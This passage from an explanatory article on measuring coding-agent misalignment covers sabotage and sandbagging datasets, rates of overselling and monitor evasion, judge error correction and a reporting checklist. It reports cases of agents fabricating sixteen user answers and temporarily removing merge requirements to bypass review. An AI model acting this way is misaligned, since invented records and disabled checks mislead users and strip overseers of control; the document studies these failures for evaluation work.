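METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes sabotage and sandbagging as intentional underperformance. It said that a lack of public, labelled examples of such incidents in realistic agent work left few ways to measure how accurately a monitor detects them. It therefore released MALT, a labelled set of 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. Calculating *r* and *f* for a verdict of "sabotage" requires labels like these.

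#### *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*

Zhang's study of 8,600 coding sessions is useful here because it avoids most claims about motive. A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means leaving the user with a better impression of the work than the evidence supports. Monitor evasion means weakening a review or test without permission. Of the public sessions, 1.8% had severe overselling and 1.9% had severe monitor evasion.

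To assess overselling, the judge must consider whether a reasonable user would be misled and whether an accurate report would have been easy to give, not whether the agent lied on purpose. A case is severe if the consequences were serious or the behaviour was flagrant. Honest mistakes don't count as severe, but the judge can't treat invented content as a mistake if the agent had no basis for it.

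In one example, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned product, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. For each one, the agent made up a specific choice and saved it as the user's decision. When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted inventing them. A verifier would be right to mark the interview as not executed. The trace proves that the record was false, but it doesn't show why the agent made the answers up.

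In one case of monitor evasion, an agent removed two requirements that blocked it from merging its code, merged the code, and then restored the requirements. This is very unlikely to have been an accident, but a deliberate act can have a mundane motive. The study found that agents often justified skipping checks as "pragmatic" for small changes, and it attributes many of the severe cases to excessive eagerness to finish.

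Judge errors can distort these rates, as they can any count of rare events. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sessions and caught 80% of the real cases, an observed 1.8% would correspond to a true rate of about 1.0%. To prevent such false alarms, the study had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue for the agent's innocence in every case flagged as severe. The second model reviewed only those cases and could not find any that the judge had missed, so the true rate could also be higher.

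The rates also don't show which model behaves worst, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks. Almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion came from one user, whose projects had unusually explicit review rules. The study left out laziness because it was hard to prove from a transcript that an agent had neglected something. This is easier to prove when the agent has written down what it planned to do, but the plan still doesn't show why the agent didn't do it.

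### What a published evaluation should report

Fiedler gives a checklist for evaluations that use a language model as a judge. Adapted to planned steps, and with some additions, it comes to the following:

- The plan steps and their criteria, the evidence the verifier could see, the exact models used as agent and verifier, and any criteria that changed after the results were in.
- The number of runs and steps for each agent, with separate counts of executed, not executed and undetermined.
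- The false-accept and false-reject rates for each agent and each main kind of step, with intervals and the number of labels behind them. For a comparison, Fiedler also asks for the difference in *J* between the agents.
- Who made the reference labels, whether they could see the verdicts, and how often they disagreed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) is a good example of candour here. It states that human experts scored only 15 of its 54 code directories and that a model calibrated against them labelled the other 39.
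- The raw pass rate next to the corrected one, with the method of correction and the agent whose steps supplied the error rates.
- What the intervals include, such as the choice of steps, the choice of labels and variation between repeated runs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* ran each test once and says that none of its results should be read as statistically significant.
- The rates for single steps and for whole plans, with verifier errors measured separately for each.
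- The number of "not executed" verdicts that a person confirmed, and the additional evidence for any claim about the agent's motives.
- A weaker conclusion if *J* is low or differs between agents. Fiedler warns against responding to such problems by picking the correction that gives the most favourable result.
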